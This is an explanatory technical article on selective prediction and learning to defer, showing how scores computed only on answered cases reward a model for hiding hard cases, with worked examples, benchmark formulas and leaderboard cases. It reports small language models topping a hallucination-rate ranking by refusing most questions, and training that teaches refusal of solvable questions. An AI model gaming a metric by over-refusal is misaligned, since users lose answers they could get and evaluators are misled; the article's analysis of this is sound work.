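# How trained deferral and abstention policies can learn to hide hard cases

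## Abstaining, deferring and routing, and what it means to hide a case

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning in which a model can decline some inputs. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even those on which it does little better than guess. A selective classifier, called a classifier with a reject option in older papers, answers when an error looks unlikely and otherwise leaves the case alone or passes it on. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine that reads the characters printed on cheques should reject a badly printed one. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

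A model that can decline to answer is appealing where errors are serious and a person is available to handle the remaining cases. But people usually judge such a model by its accuracy on the cases it answers, and leaving out a whole category of hard cases can raise that accuracy whether or not anyone else handles them well. Training that rewards this accuracy can therefore teach the model to leave those cases out.

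A model can avoid a case in three ways, which differ in who answers instead. In abstention, no one is assigned to answer. A plant-identification app abstains when it shows "no match" and leaves the user without an identification. In deferral, the model passes the case to a named decision-maker, usually a person, whose decision becomes the system's. A bank's cheque reader defers when it sends a smudged cheque to a clerk, and the bank pays the amount the clerk enters. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes deferral in medicine, where an algorithm handles the "easy" cases and a clinician handles the "difficult" ones. In routing, a first model decides which of several models will answer, usually trading accuracy against cost. A shop's chatbot might send a question about opening hours to a small, cheap model and a complicated billing dispute to a larger one.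 Sending a query to the stronger, more expensive model is called escalation.

The literature uses "abstention" and "deferral" loosely. Soen (2025) notes in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* that a human expert or another model may eventually handle the inputs on which a model abstains, and in Chow's 1970 paper rejected characters go to "rescan or manual inspection". So the same refusal can be abstention in the mathematics and deferral in practice. This looseness continues in recent work on learning to defer, which trains the decision to hand over as part of the model, and on language models that decline questions.

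### Coverage and the several kinds of risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard definitions. A selective classifier has two parts: a predictor $h$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it declines. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone:

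$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the true answer and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on answered cases, and selective accuracy is one minus that rate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, add group coverage, which is coverage within one group. A model with 90% coverage overall may answer every case in one group and none in another.

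Two further measures include the declined cases. Full-coverage risk is the error rate the model would have if it had to answer every case. Measuring it requires forced answers, which an evaluator obtains by removing the option to abstain. System risk is the error rate over all cases, including those decided by whoever receives the deferred ones. Of all these measures, it comes closest to what the people affected by the decisions experience, but it is harder to obtain because somebody has to find out how the deferred cases ended.

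Most selective models compute a confidence score and answer when it clears a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. When the model answers nothing, the formula for selective risk divides zero by zero, so authors assign a value by convention. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set selective accuracy to zero in this case.

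### Chow's rule

When should a model decline? Suppose declining costs $c$, and write $L(x)$ for the expected loss of answering input $x$. Soen's derivation, for any loss function, takes two lines:

$$\text{expected cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,L(X) + (1-g(X))\,c\big]$$

$$\text{each } x \text{ contributes } L(x) \text{ or } c, \text{ so answer exactly when } L(x) < c$$

When answers are simply right or wrong, $L(x)$ is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, so the rule is to answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold $1-c$. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) work through an example with $c = 0.2$, where the model answers above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the model only has to determine whether it exceeds the threshold.

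Chow's 1970 paper also shows that, under the optimal rule, one more percentage point of rejects removes $c$ percentage points of errors, where $c$ is the penalty for a reject if an error has a penalty of 1 and a correct answer has a penalty of 0. This reduction shrinks steadily as the threshold tightens. The machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly. This is over-abstention, and some of it is unavoidable. Chow's error rate differs from selective risk because it divides by every character that reaches the machine, including the rejected ones, so rejecting a character the machine would have read correctly never lowers it.

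The rule's weak point is $c$, which covers everything that happens after the model declines: the clerk's time, the delay, and the chance that the clerk also misreads the cheque. The 1957 paper already allowed a separate rejection cost for each character, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost as $c(x)$, so it can vary by case. If a developer sets one low value for all cases, the rule is still optimal under the assumption that every declined case is handled quickly and reliably. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the "bounded-improvement" model, which has no $c$. It seeks the highest coverage that keeps selective risk below a target, so it accounts for how many cases are declined but not for what happens to them afterwards.

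### Four kinds of hard case

Chow's rule treats two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and the same penalty for declining. But whether declining helps depends on why the expected loss is high.

Some cases are inherently ambiguous. A shadow on a scan might indicate either of two diseases, with nothing in the image to distinguish them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that more training data will not help in such cases, because the recorded features do not determine the answer. A second reader with the same image is unlikely to do much better. New information, such as another scan, would help, and a plain "cannot tell" may be the quickest way to get one ordered.

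Other cases are rare in the training data or absent from it. Hendrickx and colleagues and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) both use the term "novelty rejection" for declining such cases, and the survey lists broken sensors and data that drift over time among the causes. The model may give no warning, because most standard classifiers learn how labels depend on inputs but not how common the inputs are. A high confidence score can therefore accompany an input unlike anything in the training set. The evaluation will also miss the problem unless the test data include such cases.

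A case can also be too hard for the model but manageable for someone else. In the survey's example, a linear model cannot fit a curved boundary, so it keeps making the same mistakes however much data it gets. Jones and colleagues give a medical example, in which models trained to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays can come to rely on the chest tube that doctors commonly use to treat it, and then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most clinically because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. A radiologist who looks for the fluid itself may not share the model's weakness, so deferral should be most useful in cases like these.

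Other cases just take more resources. The model, or a stronger one, would get them right with more computing or an hour of a specialist's time. These cases are easy to overlook because the theory of selective accuracy doesn't account for them. Rabanser and Papernot break down the shortfall of real selective classifiers into label noise, limits of the model, bad ranking of cases by confidence, small samples, and a remainder for imperfect optimisation and shifted data. Label noise corresponds to the ambiguous cases, model limits to the ones beyond this model, and shifted data to at least some of the unfamiliar ones. The breakdown has no term for the computing or specialist time a case takes, though in routing that is often the whole reason for the decision.

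The kinds overlap, and a confidence of 0.6 isn't enough to tell which kind a case is. But they need different remedies. Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labelling for noise, and either a larger model or training from a stronger one for limited capacity. Declining is a reasonable stopgap for either problem, provided somebody notices which cases the model is declining.

### A thousand scans

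Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans for a hospital. 900 show common conditions, on which the model errs 4% of the time, and 100 show rare ones, on which it errs 40% of the time. If it answers every case, it makes 36 errors on the common scans and 40 on the rare ones, for a full-coverage risk of 7.6%. If it instead defers all the rare scans to doctors, the overall error rate depends on how accurately the doctors read them.

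| Arrangement | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors on common scans | Errors on rare scans | System risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 100% | 7.6% | 36 | 40 | 7.6% |
| Rare scans go to doctors who err on 10% of them | 90% | 4.0% | 36 | 10 | 4.6% |
| Rare scans go to doctors who err on 45% of them | 90% | 4.0% | 36 | 45 | 8.1% |

In both deferral rows, the model's reported accuracy rises from 92.4% to 96.0%. With good doctors, 30 fewer patients get a wrong reading than if the model had answered every case. With doctors who err on 45% of the deferred cases, perhaps generalists who have rarely seen these diseases, five more patients get a wrong reading. Selective risk is 4.0% in both rows, so it can't be used to tell the two hospitals apart.

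Chow's rule can distinguish the two hospitals if the cost of deferring, $c$, is set correctly for each. Suppose the model's confidence matches its accuracy, at 0.96 on each common scan and 0.60 on each rare one, and that wrong readings are the only cost. With the good doctors, deferring a rare scan has an expected cost of 0.10 and answering has an expected cost of 0.40, so the model should defer. With the other doctors, deferring has an expected cost of 0.45, so the model should answer. A developer who sets $c$ at 0.2 for both hospitals gets a model that defers rare scans in both, which is right only with the good doctors. A developer who requires only that selective risk be at most 4% gets the same policy, because it has the highest coverage of any policy that meets the target.

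Deferring by category is also imprecise. The model would have read 60 of the 100 deferred scans correctly, and all 36 errors on common scans remain. Rabanser and Papernot's benchmark is an imaginary ranker that puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. At 90% coverage, it would decline all 76 errors and 24 correct answers, for a selective risk of zero. The comparison shows that a model can reach a selective risk of 4.0% largely by dropping a category, with little knowledge of which answers are wrong.

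If the model abstains on the rare scans and no doctor reads them, selective risk is again 4.0%. System risk can't be calculated until someone decides how bad an unread scan is. If each one counts as an error, system risk is 13.6%.

### When a case is hidden

Leaving a case out of the model's workload is often right, and leaving it out of the model's own score may be harmless, so neither makes a case hidden. A policy hides a case when two conditions hold together:

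1. The outcome of the case drops out of the reported number, or gets lost in an average.
2. The exclusion does not serve the case, meaning that the case fares no better than it would have done with the model's own answer.

The hospital with good doctors does not meet the second condition. Its report is incomplete because the headline accuracy omits the rare scans, but those patients are better off. The hospital whose doctors have a 45% error rate hides the rare scans if it publishes only the model's 96.0% accuracy. If it also publishes the doctors' error rate on the deferred scans, the outcome is just as bad for those patients, but the problem is no longer hidden because anyone can see it in the report.

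Publishing system risk is not always enough, which is why the first condition mentions averages. Suppose the hospital retrains the model and its error rate on common scans falls from 4% to 3%, while the rare scans still go to the weaker doctors. There are now 27 errors on common scans and 45 on rare ones, for a system risk of 7.2%. That is lower than the original 7.6%, so only a breakdown by category would show that patients with rare conditions are still worse off than when the model read everything.

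The second condition takes more judgement, since it depends on an answer the model never gave and on how we weigh delay against accuracy. A patient may or may not be better off waiting six weeks for a doctor who misreads 10% of the scans than getting an immediate reading from a model that is wrong on 40%. When cases are costly, the saving from declining them usually goes to the operator. The saving can be a good reason to decline a case, but it does not benefit the case itself.

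"Hide" describes an effect on a measurement and doesn't imply that the model or the people who built it intended that effect. A hospital could choose a threshold of 0.8 without considering rare diseases, and the model could have no internal representation of a rare disease. The 100 scans would still drop out of the reported figure.

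## How scores computed on answered cases reward leaving cases out

In the scan example, selective risk fell from 7.6% to 4.0% when the model stopped reading rare scans. The same arithmetic works for any category. Suppose a model has error rate $R$ over all cases, and one category makes up a share $p$ of those cases and has error rate $r$. The category contributes $pr$ to the overall rate, which leaves $R - pr$ for everything else. If the model stops answering the category, selective risk covers only the remaining share, $1-p$:

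$$R_{\text{rest}} = \frac{R - pr}{1-p}, \qquad R - R_{\text{rest}} = \frac{p\,(r-R)}{1-p}$$

The second expression is the improvement, and it is positive whenever $r$ exceeds $R$. So the category only has to be harder than average for leaving it out to improve the score. As with the two hospitals, the formula doesn't depend on who handles the category afterwards.

Removing a hard category also makes it easier to justify removing the next one. The average error rate falls, so a category that used to be about average is now worse than average. A developer who kept following the score would end up with a model that answers only its easiest category.

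Declining low-confidence cases is less certain to raise the score than dropping a category with a known high error rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual expectation that rejecting more examples lowers selective risk. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, applies the same algebra to bands of confidence and finds that accuracy on answered cases never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if each dropped band is no more accurate than the cases above it. Real confidence signals can fail this test. When Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence signal on film ratings split by date, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did.

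### What a price or a quota changes

Developers can reduce the incentive to leave cases out by penalizing each abstention or limiting how many the model may make. Either measure also changes which category of cases the model leaves out first. For example, a tax office's chatbot might receive 1,000 questions a week, with staff answering those it declines. The staff might know pensions well but be weak on some other topics.

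| Topic | Questions | Chatbot's error rate | Staff's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing dates | 700 | 2% | 3% |
| Self-employment | 200 | 20% | 25% |
| Pensions | 60 | 30% | 5% |
| Foreign inheritances | 40 | 50% | 60% |

If the chatbot answers everything, it makes 92 errors, an error rate of 9.2%. Here is what happens under four rules for declining whole topics:

| What the developer optimises | Topics declined | Selective risk | System risk |
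|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, with one topic declined | Self-employment | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Errors plus a fixed price of 0.25 per abstention | Inheritances, pensions | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Selective risk, with coverage of at least 90% | Inheritances, pensions | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Errors plus a price equal to the staff's error rate | Pensions | 7.9% | 7.7% |

When selective risk is the only score, the chatbot declines self-employment questions first, although it does better on them than on questions about pensions or inheritances. This is because self-employment is a large topic, and the improvement formula depends on size as well as difficulty. The staff do worse on these questions than the chatbot, so the office as a whole makes more errors than if the chatbot had declined nothing.

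With a fixed penalty $c$ for each declined case, a category's error rate $r$ is compared with $c$ instead of with the average. Declining the category changes the total penalty by $p(c-r)$, which lowers the total only when $r$ is above $c$, regardless of how many other categories are already declined. As the developer lowers $c$, the system first declines the topic with the highest error rate, which here is foreign inheritances.

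A minimum coverage of 90% lets the chatbot decline 100 questions. It removes the most errors by declining questions from the topics with the highest error rates first, which in this example gives the same result as a fixed penalty for each abstention. The two rules give different results when the chatbot improves. If retraining halves all its error rates, no topic is above 25%, and at a penalty of 0.25 the chatbot gains nothing by declining. Under the coverage rule it still declines the same 100 questions, because doing so still lowers selective risk.

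Only the deferral penalty that varies by topic keeps the inheritance questions with the chatbot, which answers them badly but still better than the staff do. This arrangement has the lowest system risk in the table but the highest selective risk, so a manager who compared the four arrangements by selective risk would pick the wrong one. Setting the penalty correctly requires the staff's error rate on each topic, which no score computed on the chatbot's own answers includes.

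### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Selective risk depends on the threshold, so researchers who compare methods often want one number that covers every threshold. The most common choice, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. An evaluator sorts the $N$ test cases from most to least confident, works out the error rate on the first case, on the first two, and so on up to all $N$, and averages the results. If $E_t$ is the number of errors among the $t$ most confident cases, then

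$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{E_t}{t}$$

A lower value is better. The average extends to full coverage, so a developer can't improve it by picking a convenient threshold.

Traub and colleagues object to the weights. If the only error is on the most confident case, selective risk is 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third, and the error still counts in every later term. An error on the $k$-th most confident case adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=k}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$ to the total. With ten test cases, an error on the most confident case adds 0.29 and an error on the least confident adds 0.01.

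This can give the worse model the better score. Suppose two models each answer ten cases. Model A gets its most confident and least confident answers wrong, and model B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. Model B makes more errors and also ranks them worse, since the correct answer has the higher confidence in 43% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, against 50% for model A. But model B has the better AURC, 0.26 against 0.30.

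Traub and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They compared two ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking scored better on AURC. The other method made 446 errors, but four highly confident ones caused the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The photographs that caused such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

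Their replacement, AUGRC, divides by all $N$ cases at every step instead of by the $t$ answered ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{E_t}{N}$$

The quantity inside the sum, which they call generalized risk, is the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly. It has the same denominator as Chow's error rate from 1970. An error's weight now falls in a straight line with its place in the ranking, and models A and B score 0.11 and 0.18, in the right order. For large test sets, AUGRC also has a simple form in terms of the model's accuracy $a$ and the probability $q$ that a correct answer outranks an error:

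$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Raising either $a$ or $q$ always improves AUGRC. Across six datasets and 13 confidence-scoring methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the method that AURC had undervalued rose from eighth place to third.

AUGRC corrects the weighting but leaves most of the incentive to exclude hard cases in place. Traub and colleagues describe it as the "average risk of undetected failures", and an error counts as detected once the model declines the case, whether or not anyone then gets it right. An error ranked last has a weight of only $1/N^2$ in both scores, so a model can do well on either by ranking a hard category last. At a single threshold, generalized risk is easier to game than selective risk, because declining a case can never raise it. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk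 for a system already running at a fixed threshold, where it measures how likely the model is to be wrong about a patient whose scan it has read.

### Scores for language models

Evaluations of language models use several scores that treat "I don't know" differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "correct given attempted" score is the share of attempted questions that the tested model answers correctly, which is the same as selective accuracy.

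In the 2024 results, the ranking of two models already depended on whether declined questions were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and got 44.5% of the rest right, while GPT-4o declined 1% and got 38.0% of the rest right. Claude therefore had the higher accuracy on attempted questions, although GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude only 28.9%. In every hundred questions, GPT-4o attempted 34 more than Claude, and got about nine more right and 25 more wrong. Those extra attempts are worth making only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.38 of the credit for a right one.

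Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of "correct given attempted" and the share of all questions answered correctly. A model can raise this score by guessing, a loophole they credit the computer scientist Adam Kalai with pointing out. An extra guess helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would help. To avoid this loophole, they suggest a score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers.

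*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses such a penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and its instructions say that declining is better than answering wrongly. The Omniscience Index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a partly correct answer or a refusal. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

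In the table below, $C$, $P$, $I$ and $D$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined questions, and $N$ is the total. The last column follows from the formulas and ignores partly correct answers.

| Score | Formula | Declining a question helps when the model's chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $C/N$ | never, whatever the chance |
| Correct given attempted | $C/(C+I)$ | below the current score |
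| F-score | $2C/(N+C+I)$ | below half the current score |
| Omniscience Index | $100\,(C-I)/N$ | below 50% |
| Hallucination rate | $I/(P+I+D)$ | any value, even 100% |

The hallucination rate is the easiest score to improve by declining questions. Declining a question the model would have got wrong shrinks the numerator, and declining one it would have got right increases the denominator, so the rate falls in both cases. Selective accuracy drops when a model declines questions it can answer well, whereas the hallucination rate makes this over-abstention look like better behaviour.

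The index is safer, because declining helps only on questions that the model would more often get wrong than right. But a model that refuses everything scores zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered the problem rare in practice, because no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

Within a year, very small models had gone well below that. MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, declined the vast majority of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives MiniCPM5-1B's index as −1, when other models under two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. In August 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. With that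 index and hallucination rate, it must have answered at most about one question in a hundred correctly. The most accurate model at the time, Claude Fable 5, got 65% right.

A visitor to the web page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked whether the model's ranking above the frontier models was a mistake. The developers replied that it wasn't necessarily one, but that a small model can get such a result by frequently refusing to answer, so readers should also look at its answer rate and accuracy. They had left the ranking out of the model's description for this reason.

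A larger model in the same family, MiniCPM5-2B, shows the same effect on the index itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of the full set right and scored −12. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right but scored −53, because it attempted far more questions and got most of them wrong.

The scores still rank different models first on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on the index, now called the net score, with 67. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, is third at 8%.

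By the two conditions in the previous section, the small models are mostly not hiding anything. A model can have an index of −70 only if it gets no more than 15% of the questions right, so a model of this size that answers freely will usually be wrong, and a user is better off with "I don't know". But it is misleading to read a low hallucination rate as a sign of knowledge. A model that knows the answers and refuses to give them could have the same rate, and telling it apart from a model that doesn't know them requires forcing both to answer.

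### Scoring that pays for guessing

Most benchmarks have the opposite effect and discourage abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because ordinary right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. A correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure. Giving the models a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

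Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented details. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough while the main leaderboards still penalize uncertainty.

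Right-or-wrong scoring and selective accuracy create opposite incentives because they penalize declining differently. Right-or-wrong scoring penalizes a declined question as much as an error, so the model should answer everything. Selective accuracy doesn't penalize declining, so a model can raise its score by declining any question that is harder than average. The Omniscience Index falls between the two. Relative to a correct answer, a declined question loses half as many points as an error.

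The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the price in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With probability $q$ of being right, answering has a positive expected score exactly when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } q > t$$

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, as in the Omniscience Index, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of nine. This is Chow's rule with $c = 1-t$. Stating the target in the prompt means one model can do best under every penalty. Otherwise a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution suits every penalty. An evaluator can also vary the stated $t$ and check whether the model refuses more often as it rises.

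The proposal is a clear improvement on both extremes, since a model gains nothing by refusing questions it is likely to get right. But it still applies one penalty to every question in a test. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the users. At the tax office, a single target would still have the chatbot decline questions about foreign inheritances before those about pensions, although the staff do better than the chatbot only on pensions. A sound score can also be a poor training signal. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that rewarding a model this way can teach it to refuse questions it can still solve.

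### Surgeons' report cards

People respond to such scores too. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the results of coronary bypass surgery. Supporters hoped that patients would find better surgeons and that hospitals would improve. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* recounts sceptics' warnings that doctors could raise their ranking by turning away the most severely ill patients.

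Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this by comparing the two states with the rest of the country over time, using national records of elderly Medicare patients. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but the researchers found that, on balance, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run. They could detect the harm because they followed patients at risk of heart surgery, including those who never had the operation.

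## What learning-to-defer objectives count and what they leave out

A training objective can also cover every case, as the report-card study covered every patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an objective that scores the final decision, whether the model or a person made it. They called this approach learning to defer.

The set-up has one model and one decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge. On each case the model either predicts or passes, and if it passes, the decision-maker decides. The decision-maker may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further medical tests, but may also be biased or inconsistent. Training can't change the decision-maker, so the model has to adapt to them.

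Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes on case $i$ and 0 if it predicts. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defer}} = \sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L^M_i + s_i\,L^D_i\Big]$$

where $L^M_i$ is the loss from the model's prediction on case $i$ and $L^D_i$ is the loss from the decision-maker's. Each case adds exactly one loss to the sum. Passing on a case doesn't remove it, but replaces the model's loss with the decision-maker's. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, the sum divided by the number of cases is the system risk.

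### Rejection as a special case

The older approach, rejection learning, charges the model a fixed penalty for every pass:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}} = \sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L^M_i + s_i\,\gamma_{\text{reject}}\Big]$$

The two objectives differ only in the last term. Madras and colleagues prove that they coincide when the decision-maker has the same loss $\alpha$ on every case, as someone who is never wrong would with $\alpha = 0$. Suppose the deferral objective also includes a fixed charge $\gamma_{\text{defer}}$ for each pass. Then

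$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L^M_i + s_i\,\alpha + s_i\,\gamma_{\text{defer}}\Big] = \sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L^M_i + s_i\,(\alpha+\gamma_{\text{defer}})\Big]$$

and the right-hand side is the rejection objective with $\gamma_{\text{reject}} = \alpha + \gamma_{\text{defer}}$.

So Chow's rule with a single cost $c$ is right for a decision-maker who does equally well on every case, which few people do. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and defers to a doctor on any scan that might show one. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it may be better for the model to predict despite its uncertainty.

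The full learning-to-defer objective rewards deferring a category of cases only if the decision-maker makes fewer errors on it than the model does. Suppose the category makes up a share $p$ of all cases, the model's error rate on it is $r$ and the decision-maker's is $e$. Deferring it changes system risk by $p(e-r)$, which is a reduction only if $e < r$. With a fixed penalty $c$, the change was $p(c-r)$, which doesn't depend on $e$. With selective risk, deferring the category counted as an improvement whenever it was harder than average for the model.

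This works only if the deferral rule can tell categories apart. If it can't distinguish two diseases, it must treat them alike, and a large gain on one can outweigh a loss on the other.

### Making the objective trainable

Gradient-based training can't directly minimise the number of wrong decisions, because that number changes in jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

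Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two labels. They treat "defer" as one more label. A network that chooses among $K$ diseases gets $K+1$ outputs, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities $q$ that add up to one. If $y$ is the true label, $m$ is the expert's answer and $\perp$ stands for deferring, the loss on one training case is

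$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The first term rewards probability on the true label. The second rewards probability on deferring, but only in cases that the expert got right. If label $k$ has true probability $\eta_k$ and the expert is right with probability $a$ on inputs like this one, the best outputs are

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+a}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so deferring gets the highest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label. For example, if the most likely diagnosis for a rare scan has a probability of 0.60 and the doctor is right 90% of the time, that diagnosis gets 0.32 and deferring gets 0.47, so the model defers. If the doctor is right only 55% of the time, the diagnosis gets 0.39 and deferring gets 0.35, so the model answers.

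An inconsistent objective can include every case and still produce a model that keeps cases it should hand over. Mozannar and Sontag extended the earlier loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two classes, proved that this version is inconsistent, and tested it on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their simulated experts recognised some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed at the others. The trained model never deferred. Its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model looked better than the expert everywhere.

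A consistent surrogate can also fail when the model is too simple to represent the best solution. Mozannar and Sontag describe data from two groups, a classifier that can only separate labels with a straight line, and an expert who handles the larger group perfectly. A line fitted to all the data separates the labels in neither group, but a line fitted to the smaller group works well if the expert takes the rest. In 200 such simulations, a model trained only on the expert's mistakes beat separately trained parts by an average of 6.4 percentage points in system accuracy. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a surrogate for limited models. If some available classifier and deferral rule make no errors together, optimising this surrogate is guaranteed to find such a pair.

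Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, identified another weakness in the softmax version. Solving the formula above for the expert's accuracy gives $a = q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$, which exceeds 1, an impossible accuracy, whenever $q_\perp$ is above one half. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 makes the expert appear to have no risk of error on those images, so anyone who relied on the estimates would miss some of the errors on deferred cases.

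Their alternative replaces the softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no predictions, one for whether each label is right and one for whether the expert is right. The prediction about the expert is always a valid probability, and the loss is also consistent. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points.

### Choosing among several experts

Recent learning-to-defer methods let the model choose among several experts, who may be people or other models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes single-stage methods, which learn the predictor and the deferral rule together, from two-stage methods, which start with an already trained predictor and learn only the rule.

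Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts often makes a system worse in practice, though in theory it can't hurt, because the best rule can ignore anyone unhelpful. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with simulated experts who each knew five breeds of dog especially well. When the number of experts rose from four to twenty, system error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% under the several-expert version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% under the one-against-all version. They trace the problem to the denominator $1+a$, which becomes one plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With twenty experts, this denominator squeezes the labels' probabilities so close together that the classifier struggles to learn which is highest.

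The same thing happened with human annotators. On the image dataset MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight under the softmax loss cut the model's coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, from 61% to 44%, while system error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%. Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards deferral to only one expert per training case, the one the model already favours among those who were right. With eight annotators, it reduced the error to 13.4%.

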